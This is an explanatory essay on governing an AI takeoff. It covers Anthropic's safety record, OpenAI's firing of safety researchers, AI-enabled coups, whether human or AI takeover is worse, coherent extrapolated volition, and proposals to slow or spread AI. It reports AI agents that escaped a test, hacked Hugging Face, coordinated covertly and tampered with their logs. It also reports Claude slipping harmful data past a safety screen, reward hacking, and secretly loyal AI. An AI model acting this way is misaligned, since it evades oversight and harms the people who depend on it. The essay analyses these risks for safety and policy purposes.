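NPR reports that an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, which could protect a decision to delay a dangerous model. But the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could combine to neutralise the trust in a dispute over safety. They would have a lot of money at stake, since employees own about $232 billion of the company, or roughly $44 million each on average.

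Two of the requirements, research closure and strong security, also make the others harder to check because both mean telling outsiders less. The public then has to rely more on the project's own account of its leaders' judgement and its alignment work. Chan and colleagues describe the companies' voluntary reporting on automated AI research as incomplete and uneven.

### Is Anthropic a safe AI company?

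Anthropic is the main test of the argument for a careful developer, because it has made that argument central to its identity. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will develop and release more capable models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the company for withdrawing its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. On his reading, it now commits to safety only if it is in the lead.

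Anthropic argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, that "could result in a world that is less safe". This follows from the argument for putting a careful developer first. But it also means the company promises least when the race is closest, which is when rivals are most likely to cut corners too. A commitment that holds only for the leader would do little to increase d in a close race.

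At the share sale in November, Amodei made what sounded like an unconditional promise that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure. The test will be whether the company accepts a long and expensive delay while a rival overtakes it. AI companies have not always kept their policies on other subjects when faced with competition. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers note that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI.

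On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though the company itself warns that people could lose control of such AI and that it could put too much power in a few hands. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports three main charges from the organisers:

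- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its scaling policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. They include Soares, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views can't all be endorsing Yudkowsky's position, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about whether alignment is achievable. The signatories complain that Anthropic alone uses a reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. They don't claim that its rivals are safer, and they describe the rivals as racing too.

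Anthropic rejects this. Its spokesperson told Nolan that it remains true to its vision of AI that puts "safety and humans at the center". Anthropic says its approach shows a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. That could be true even if Anthropic were more careful than its rivals. Suppose a careful company has a 50% chance of being first and a 40% chance of failing at alignment if it is, so it contributes 20 percentage points to the total risk. A careless rival with a 20% chance of being first and an 80% chance of failing contributes only 16. The careful company is more likely to cause a disaster, but the world would still be safer if it replaced the rival.

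Some people who have worked at the companies doubt that they differ much. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. One researcher's judgement can't establish how either company would behave in a takeoff, but few critics have worked at both.

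### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The dispute at OpenAI began when the company lost control of a group of its AI agents. In July 2026, it revealed that the agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents at about 1,200. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

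On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the company alleged that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the three denied in an open letter that they had mishandled sensitive information, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day.

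Kelvin Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said an investigation found the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what they had done.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three said they feared that how the company handled the dismissals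 had made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A project that met Yudkowsky's requirements for closure and security would also dismiss people who leaked important secrets. But it would need staff who felt free to report bad news, and evaluators who could hear it from them directly. If OpenAI showed an independent investigator what the researchers had shared and which rule they had broken, the investigator could judge whether the company was protecting its secrets or its reputation. It would be just as informative to know whether current staff still speak freely to METR, because METR's next investigation will depend on what they are willing to tell it.

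## If the AI obeys, does it matter whom?

If a builder solves alignment and its superintelligence does whatever its controllers ask, the outcome depends on who those controllers are, and they may not be the people who built it. If the AI gave them a decisive strategic advantage, they could impose their wishes on everyone else.

### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator depends on many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to collect taxes, and most of the population has to keep working. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Some troops changed sides, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

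Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that ruins it. The chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Real people watch one another, so refusals tend to cluster, but a smaller plot still gives fewer people the chance to stop it.

An obedient AI that could do these people's jobs would make their refusal irrelevant. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key functions of the state could eventually reduce the human support anyone needs to seize or keep power. The army is the clearest case, because once robots and drones can defeat human soldiers, it no longer matters much whether the soldiers would fire on a crowd.

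Rulers also need people's work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of a takeoff, compares a country whose AI does nearly everything to a poor country with giant oil fields. In both, almost all government revenue comes from one industry, so the government could pay its bills even if the whole population went on strike.

Many dictators lose power to their own allies, and AI could protect them from this. A ruler with a loyal AI security service could discard even the supporters who helped with the takeover. Bad human governments have usually been temporary, but one like this might last indefinitely.

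### How a small group could take control

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three main risk factors: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI.

An AI that perfectly obeys whoever is at the top of an army or company would fit the existing chain of command, but it would also carry out illegal orders that a human officer could refuse. *AI 2027* describes the possibility that a president claims direct command of military AI as commander-in-chief. If the developers had rushed the AI's training and stressed following orders, it might do anything that wasn't flagrantly illegal. Developers could instead train an AI to refuse to help with a coup.

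A few people with access to an AI's training could make it secretly loyal to them while it appeared to serve everyone. If it then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on until AI systems throughout the government and the army shared it. Someone with open authority over an AI could also create a secret loyalty. For example, if an AI's rules tell it to obey the chief executive, the chief executive could order it to make the next generation secretly obey him or her too. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think this would probably be legal.

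Claude got harmful training data past a safety screen, which is some evidence that such a plot could work. But that data caused general bad behaviour, and a reliable loyalty to one person might be much harder to hide.

Exclusive access could be enough without either kind of loyalty. A politician with much better AI than anyone else would get better advice on which alliances to form and deals to accept, and could gain a small advantage each time. Chan and colleagues also mention targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. They add that checks on power would hold up better if AI spread quickly. A hard takeoff works against this by widening the leader's advantage.

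### Would an AI takeover be worse?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that it would be worse for a person to seize power using AI than for an AI to seize it. He questions the view, common among people who worry about losing control of AI, that human control is the safe outcome.

Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. People fall well short of their own moral standards. Evolution rewarded selfishness whenever our ancestors could get away with it, and ordinary life still does, because nobody can read our thoughts or watch us all the time. Developers can monitor an AI far more closely during training, and they put enormous effort into rewarding it for honesty and kindness. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to behave better than the average person.

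But an average AI would probably not seize power, and neither would an average person. We need to compare the AIs and the people that would, which depends on how widely each group varies as well as on its average. Suppose we score every agent on how good its values are, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. Humans average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but their standard deviation is 3, because we know much less about what future AI will want. Any agent that scores below −2 seizes power if it can.

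About 2% of the humans and 16% of the AI systems fall below that line. The typical AI is better than the typical human, but the AI systems that take over are worse on average than the humans who do, scoring −3.6 compared with −2.4.

Davidson argues that whether an agent seizes power depends less on its long-term goals than on whether it respects the law, other people's freedom and their right to correct it. An AI takeover would show that training had failed to make the AI accept human control. It would be weaker evidence that the AI had terrible goals, because an AI with fairly good goals might also seize power to pursue them.

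The last column of the table allows for this. The same shares of humans and AI systems seize power as before, but now those who seize it are the least willing to accept limits on their power. This unwillingness correlates with bad values at 0.8 in humans and only 0.3 in AI systems.

| | Average of the whole group | Average of those that seize power, if only values matter | Average of those that seize power, if willingness to accept limits matters |
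|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| AI systems | 1 | −3.6 | −0.4 |

The ranking reverses. If the correlation were the same in both groups, the AI systems would rank ahead only when it was below about 0.45. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real correlations, so the argument can't establish which takeover would be worse. It does show that good average behaviour by AI doesn't settle the question.

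Davidson argues that people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). They may also be sadistic or want revenge, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to make anyone suffer for its own sake. But people often behave badly to get ahead, and a ruler who already had complete power and vast wealth would have less reason to.

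Competence matters to Davidson as well. A superintelligent AI would be less likely than a human ruler to make a catastrophic mistake, such as mishandling a threat from a rival, but this advantage disappears if the ruler takes the AI's advice.

Davidson's main doubt is about training. Today's models learn much of their character from people who reward them for being helpful, honest and harmless. Future models may do most of their training on automated tasks, which reward finishing on time, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI driven mainly by those goals might fill the future with efficient work that is of no value to anybody. The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues strengthens this doubt, because cheating on automated tasks led their model to misbehave more widely.

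One reader replied to Davidson that AI also learns from human writing, including its prejudice and bad behaviour. Davidson had already allowed for this and was relying on later training to correct it. The reader's stronger objection was that great competence is only partly reassuring, because the more capable a ruling AI is, the more damage a small mistake could do before anyone could stop it.

The ranking also depends on whose interests count. Davidson mostly compares how well each ruler would use the very long-term future. Someone who cares more about the people alive now might prefer a human ruler, since few would want everyone dead. In the faster of the two endings of *AI 2027*, by contrast, a misaligned AI kills everyone with a bioweapon.

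Even if an AI takeover would be worse than a human coup, a successful coup might not be preventing one. One reply in a forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that coups would mainly replace futures in which nobody takes over. If an AI can seize a country and then hand it to the person who gave the order, alignment is probably working, so an AI takeover was less likely anyway. A failed coup could be just as dangerous, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with a great deal of power and could hardly ask other people to monitor it. If the AI were misaligned, it would have an easy chance to take over for itself.

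### How far apart are human values?

A ruler who isn't cruel could still want a future that other people would hate. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the fear that an AI with slightly wrong values would destroy nearly everything worthwhile and applies it to people. Human values also differ from one person to another, so if a small difference is catastrophic in an AI with unlimited power, it might be just as catastrophic in a human with that power.

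Different moral systems mostly agree about everyday life because people developed them to fit the same familiar cases. The argument is that they can diverge in extreme cases. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander. On San Francisco's train network, the red and green lines both run from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but then the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who only wants to prevent suffering would both pay for a hospital. But if they could rearrange the whole universe, the first might fill it with happiness and the second might leave it empty.

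People might still disagree about values after thinking for longer. Yudkowsky argues that false beliefs get corrected because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing similarly corrects unusual values. An AI could therefore think carefully about its values and end up with almost any values. Carlsmith replies that the same could be true of people. He has friends who would be content with an endless repetition of one perfect experience, or with a happy life inside a simulation, while Yudkowsky considers futures like these nearly worthless.

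If even small differences in values make someone unsafe to trust with absolute power, people should trust nobody but themselves. They couldn't even trust themselves next year, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than an AI with arbitrary goals. But anyone who trusts other people with absolute power and distrusts every AI needs to explain why small differences in values matter in AIs but not in people.

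The argument also depends on agreement breaking down at the extremes, which may not always happen. Suppose two people score a million possible futures, with zero for an average one. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.9. On average, each person's favourite future is then worth 90% as much to the other person as that person's own favourite. The figure would still be 90% with a billion futures. A more powerful search does extra damage only if the correlation weakens among the most extreme options, as it does when the train lines separate. Carlsmith agrees that the argument needs a fuller account of when and why that happens.

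One reason to hope that people's values would converge on reflection is that we have similar bodies, genes and brains, and most of us want friendship, love and some fun. Carlsmith accepts the similarities but says nobody has shown they are enough, and he calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended" hypothesis. He also mentions a more optimistic argument from Katja Grace, which applies to both people and AI. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI trained to produce faces almost never leaves out the nose. An AI that learned its values from people might likewise get them slightly wrong without missing anything essential.

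Abundance could make a ruler's selfishness less harmful. If the economy grew a thousandfold and the ruler kept 99.9% of it, the remaining 0.1% would be as large as today's economy. But others would get that share only if the ruler cared about them at least a little, and no amount of wealth would satisfy a desire for revenge or for higher status than everyone else. Carlsmith adds that if desires that can be fully satisfied would make human rulers safe, builders could try to give an AI such desires too.

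People with different values can also bargain. Suppose one group wants to preserve life on Earth as it is, and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds. If they fought, each might have a 50% chance of getting everything, but if the first group took the Earth and the second took the galaxies, both would get nearly all they wanted. Two AI systems make a similar deal in *AI 2027*, where a misaligned Chinese AI cares so little about the Earth that it trades the planet for a share of the resources in space.

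A bargain requires each side to have something the other needs or fears. A single ruler with an obedient superintelligence would not need to bargain with anyone. Carlsmith therefore sees the alignment problem as partly a problem about the balance of power. Societies have never relied on everybody wanting the same things, and they use checks and balances to stop any one person from gaining absolute power. Carlsmith warns that having many powerful agents isn't enough, because people could still lose everything if none of those agents cared about them.

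One of his readers made a related point about population growth. Every new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few of us would be better off if the Earth had 800 million people instead of eight billion. Living among agents with different values is normally fine, and can even help, as long as they don't unite against you.

In a later essay, Carlsmith stresses that human values include tolerance and respect for people with other values. A tolerant ruler would let people live in ways the ruler disliked. Whether the controllers would share their power or give it up may therefore matter more than which future they would choose for themselves.

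### A committee in control

In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, a group has to make this choice. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published the scenario in April 2025 as a forecast, not a recommendation. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI does more and more of its own research. In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that the newest model may be working against the company. A joint committee of executives and officials then votes six to four to slow down.

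To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president makes five rival companies close their AI projects and sell OpenBrain most of their chips, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The new models are eventually aligned, and the committee controls them.

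Some committee members fantasise about taking over the world. Conscience restrains a few of them. Others worry that their allies or the AI might betray them, or that safety staff would discover a hidden loyalty by reading the AI's reasoning. As further safeguards, the committee requires its full approval for any change to the AI's rules and lets every member read the others' conversations with it. A would-be ruler still needs other people's cooperation, but the number of people who could refuse has fallen from millions to about 20.

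The committee gives both main parties equal help from the AI in the 2028 election, partly on principle and partly because a member might tell the press if it didn't. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't think this arrangement could last. Sooner or later the public would realise how much power the committee had, and the members would have to give up that power or use the AI to end democracy. The scenario treats both outcomes as plausible. A split committee might let Congress take control, and power could spread from there. But some members might fear that a more open government would uncover their past crimes, and the AI could offer them a plan to end democracy with almost no risk of failure.

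Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that if alignment works, power will probably go to at least ten people, who would be too divided to impose a crushing dictatorship. But such a group could shrink if a simple majority could expel the other members. On a committee of 20, 11 people could remove nine, then six of the 11 could remove five, and four of the six could remove two, leaving four people after three votes. Members who saw this coming would have reason to oppose the first expulsion, since they might be next.

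Even a committee that behaved well at home would make decisions for billions of people who had no say in choosing it. Around 2030 in the scenario, AI systems orchestrate a bloodless coup in China, and elections follow. Countries then join a world government plainly under American control. Many people might welcome this, but the outcome depends on whose orders the winning AI followed.

Events have kept fairly close to the scenario's technical forecasts. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the expected pace. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had found the scenario far-fetched, wrote after a year that many of its specific predictions now seemed "scarily close" to reality.

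On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate, an acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, some time in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their calculation relies heavily on METR's uncertain estimate for a single company. Mowshowitz's round-up of reactions, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), found many sceptics.

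The scenario has been less accurate about how close the race is. It put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, but several companies are close together at the front. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore imagines a version in which two American rivals are only one month behind the leader. China is also closer than expected. The scenario put its best company about six months behind in mid-2026, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was two to three months behind on public benchmarks late in the year.

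Close competition keeps any single group from having exclusive access to the best AI, which is good protection against a coup as long as nobody pulls ahead. But if one company's AI did take off, a handful of the company's executives would probably be the first to control it. The committee in the scenario at least included government officials and former competitors who could object, and the government set it up only after a whistleblower had gone to the press.

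## Can the outcome be made to depend less on who gets there first?

Some proposals would make it matter less who handles a takeoff by designing the AI to do much the same thing whoever builds it. Others would keep any one group from getting far enough ahead to decide the outcome alone.

### Values that don't come from the programmer

One aim of *Creating Friendly AI* was "programmer independence", meaning that an AI's final values should not depend on who programmed it. Yudkowsky pictured a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. An AI that copied its programmer's conclusion would favor her party's side of the road, but one that learned her goal of fewer accidents could study the accident figures and would choose the same side whichever party she belonged to.

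He therefore wanted the AI to learn its programmers' moral beliefs and what caused them. People who have to justify a belief usually appeal to something their listeners also accept, so the further back the AI traced the reasons, the less they would reflect one person. He expected two AIs with different teachers to end up much closer to each other than the teachers were. If both teachers wanted the result not to depend on them, the AIs would quite probably be identical.

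He divided each person's mind into three layers: the mental machinery that nearly all humans share, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and ideas. The AI's values should rest on the first two. Selfish desires would then mostly cancel out because each favours a different person, while wishes for fairness would add up. If 5% of people each want the whole solar system for themselves, they can't form a bloc against the 95% who want equal shares.

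Some differences between programmers could remain, as long as what anyone stood to gain or lose from them was tiny compared with what everyone would gain. People would then have little reason to fight over who wrote the program.

Group loyalties are harder to cancel out than selfishness, because a billion people who want their own religion to prevail form a bloc. The 2001 design would leave out their religion as part of the personal layer, but many of them would see that choice as the programmer's bias.

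### What would people want if they knew more?

Yudkowsky (2004) made the idea more specific in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The AI would work out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were, and it would act only where those wishes agreed.

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it's in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without giving him what he wants. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people but really because he hates him. Yet Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to stop hating anyone. An AI that could detect all this would not treat Steve's death as something Fred wants.

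Agreement would depend on how strong and settled people's wishes were, as well as how many people shared them, so a weak, confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, settled one among 10%. The AI would also need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them away from a disaster. If it found human wishes too chaotic to predict, it should stop in a visible and harmless way. The procedure was only a starting point, because people's extrapolated wishes could replace it with a constitution, a different procedure or no AI at all.

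Yudkowsky also wanted to give people no reason to fight over the starting design. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to worry about ruining the future. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. They might instead tell him not to trust his present opinions and to include everyone on Earth in the extrapolation. He would give them the same advice. They expect a wiser humanity to choose Islam and he doesn't, but both can accept the procedure despite disagreeing about its result.

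Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, but they could agree on an AI that follows the rules of evidence. The comparison assumes that something like evidence can settle moral disagreements. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether projects that wanted to avoid a fight would still find something to fight over.

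### Disagreement, selfishness and who counts

Carlsmith's doubt about whether human values converge applies to this plan. Arbital answers that an AI should act where people agree, such as by stopping a rogue machine from turning everyone into paperclips, and leave other matters alone, such as people's choice of pizza toppings. This works when leaving a question alone harms nobody, but it works less well for a question like who may settle distant galaxies, because doing nothing would favour whoever got there first.

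People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky worried that 80% of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to prevent this with a built-in bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three of any ten rights wrong.

Arbital suggests that the AI first extrapolate everyone's wishes, then check whether the result is acceptable under the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If not, it would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would lead to unchecked power being used with no concern for others. If that result also failed the check, the AI would shut down. This could prevent a horrific outcome, but it also gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

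Another safeguard is a "Last Judge", one person who looks at the predicted future and answers only yes or no. But real moral progress can look like a disaster. Yudkowsky pointed out that in 1800 even most American abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so a judge from that time might have vetoed the world of 2000. Without a judge, though, a programming error could go unnoticed.

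The programmers could also reject one result after another until they got a future they liked. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries. Choosing among three results gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, compared with four bits if they could choose among 16.

The rules for bargaining also matter. Suppose a lottery makes one person dictator if people can't agree, and 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else. Give a good future a value of 1, an empty universe 0 and hell −100. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, worse than an empty universe. They would do better to give the 1% everything in exchange for a promise not to build hell. Arbital credits this problem to Thomas Cederborg and accepts that it rules out the lottery as a starting point.

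Another dispute is over whose wishes the AI should consider. Arbital would count every living person, including young children and people who have never heard of AI, but not animals or the dead. It argues that the AI would protect animals anyway if people would choose that on reflection, and that "everyone alive now" is an obvious line that people can agree on.

One commenter on the page disagreed, arguing that people could also defend weighting votes by present influence, or giving votes to everyone who has ever lived. Equal votes would take much influence from researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the project needs, and so could cause the kind of conflict they were meant to prevent. The commenter accepted that enormous wealth would satisfy people who only want happy lives, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world.

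Finally, nobody knows how to build such an AI. Arbital describes the plan as far too difficult for a first superintelligence. It suggests using the first one for a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and agreeing beforehand to use a later one for coherent extrapolated volition. The world would then have to trust whoever controlled the first AI to keep that agreement when they had the most power to break it.

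### Constitutions and law-following AI

Companies have so far chosen a much simpler approach. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a "model spec". Both documents set out how the company's models should behave. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the content would be left to humanity, whereas a company writes its own document and can rewrite it. The result still depends on the builder, but publication lets outsiders compare what the builder says it wants with what the model does.

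Chan and colleagues suggest that governments publish similar information about the AI they use. They also suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law. An AI that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that human soldiers and officials provide by refusing to take part in a coup.

Such an AI would still follow a bad law, and a group that controlled the legislature could change the law first. Some dangerous orders may already be legal, such as a chief executive's order to make the next AI secretly loyal to him or her. A model might also have been trained to ignore its published rules in rare situations, so outsiders would need to inspect its training as well as the rules.

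### Slowing the leader down

None of these designs helps if the first builder ignores them. In a 2003 exchange with Yudkowsky, Bill Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky's theory of friendly AI failed to recognise the importance of politics in making AI safe. Recent proposals give politics a much larger role.

Chan and colleagues, who include senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to start by finding out what is happening inside AI companies. The companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, who approves wider internal use of new systems, and what has gone wrong. Outside evaluators could test a system before the company used it internally, since a takeoff could begin long before any public release. Evaluators could also work inside the company permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.

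Governments could then make further development conditional on good monitoring of automated research, or limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. Such a limit would reduce the advantage of being first. If developers could double their software's efficiency at most once a year, a three-month lead would never make the leader's software more than 1.19 times as efficient as a rival's, compared with 14 times by year 5.5 on the accelerating growth curve worked out earlier (p = 1.25).

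A limit like this works only if nobody can secretly ignore it. Suppose the leader obeys it, while a secret project starts with software half as efficient and improves at the unrestricted rate. If AI does all the research and neither side adds chips, how long the secret project takes to overtake the leader depends mostly on how many chips it has.

| Secret project's chips, compared with the leader's | Time to overtake the leader |
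|---|---|
| The same number | 4 years |
| Half | 10 years |
| A quarter | 19 years |
| A tenth | 39 years |

Stealing the leader's software at the start would cut the last figure only to about 32 years, though repeated thefts would cut it further. Inspectors would therefore need to find most of the chips, but not all of them. Chan and colleagues recommend closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, with ways to pause particular jobs, and more work on checking that companies and countries keep to an agreement.

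They also warn that a government could abuse these powers by slowing research at every company except one it favours. For example, it could approve that company's safety plan in a week and keep its rivals waiting for a year. This would make the outcome depend more on one group than if the government had done nothing. Publishing the criteria, applying them to every company and letting an independent body hear appeals would make such favouritism harder, though not impossible.

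Several governments could replace the competing companies with one joint project. This would remove the pressure to beat a rival by cutting corners, unless someone started a second project in secret. But it would deliberately create a single winner, so the member governments would need to agree in advance who could give the AI orders and who could stop it. No member should be able to change those rules alone.

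### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal is *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*. *AI 2040* recommends, rather than forecasts, a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough for the world to prepare.

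*a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* describes a scenario in which the United States and China first agree to pause research on more capable AI, and the rest of the world joins them. Each country declares its computing infrastructure. All new training runs then stop, probably with checks that chips are only running existing models. A permanent halt, called Plan S in the scenario, would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps at a more dangerous time, and the longer it lasted, the more time a secret project would have to succeed.

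Plan A therefore allows progress to continue, but bans a runaway intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep their decisions reversible. Life would still change extremely fast. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, and world output grows about 200-fold during the decade, doubling roughly every 16 months.

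Plan A needs two rival governments to take superintelligence seriously at the same time and to trust each other's inspections. One reader of AI Futures Project's announcement doubted the first part, because most politicians treat AI and relations with China as separate subjects. The reader also thought the scenario had missed the obvious possibility that a worried American government might take over the AI companies. It could use existing emergency powers, and voters who disliked the companies might approve. Control would then pass from several companies to one government, which is close to the opposite of Plan A's aim.

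*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty that would forbid superintelligence until people could develop it safely. It acknowledges that under the treaty the United States would lose its lead in AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and inspections could expose secrets, but argues that a race would be worse. A country that expects to win the race safely will not accept that argument, so the treaty depends on persuading the leading country that its lead is worth less than it seems.

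### Spreading AI widely

The opposite remedy is to let many people have powerful AI, so that nobody has much more of it than anyone else. Chan and colleagues think this could help preserve checks on power. They suggest giving citizens and civil society timely access to AI that can detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI by others.

Wide access also helps attackers, and defenders can't always keep up. In computer security, AI could find and repair weaknesses about as fast as it exploited them. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Each additional developer also increases the risk that someone loses control of an AI. If ten projects each had an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escaped, the chance of at least one escape would be about 40%.

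Spreading AI might not prevent a single winner. Open-weight models are now about three to four months behind the leading public ones, but in a hard takeoff that lead could be decisive. A slower takeoff would let more people keep up, which is why Plan A combines a limit on speed with wider access. Publishing a model's weights makes any later limit harder to enforce, because nobody can recall the copies. Renting out access spreads most of the benefits and lets the developer cut off dangerous users, but also its opponents.

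### Who can decide now?

The leaders of a few companies currently decide how far to automate AI research and when to stop. Some state laws require these companies to disclose more about their safety work. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Chan and colleagues say that both laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have serious gaps, because they either don't properly cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify which measurements companies must report. A company could therefore follow the rules and still tell outsiders very little about an approaching takeoff.

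The federal government relies on a voluntary framework. Members of Congress have proposed the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, but none is law.

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but their talks are far from the verified agreement that Plan A requires. Chan and colleagues recommend smaller steps that need less trust. Governments could share information about incidents, agree on which warning signs to report to one another, and run war games to find out how a takeoff might lead to conflict. They could also make emergency plans now and decide what evidence would trigger them, because new laws and institutions can take years to establish and a hard takeoff might last only a few months.
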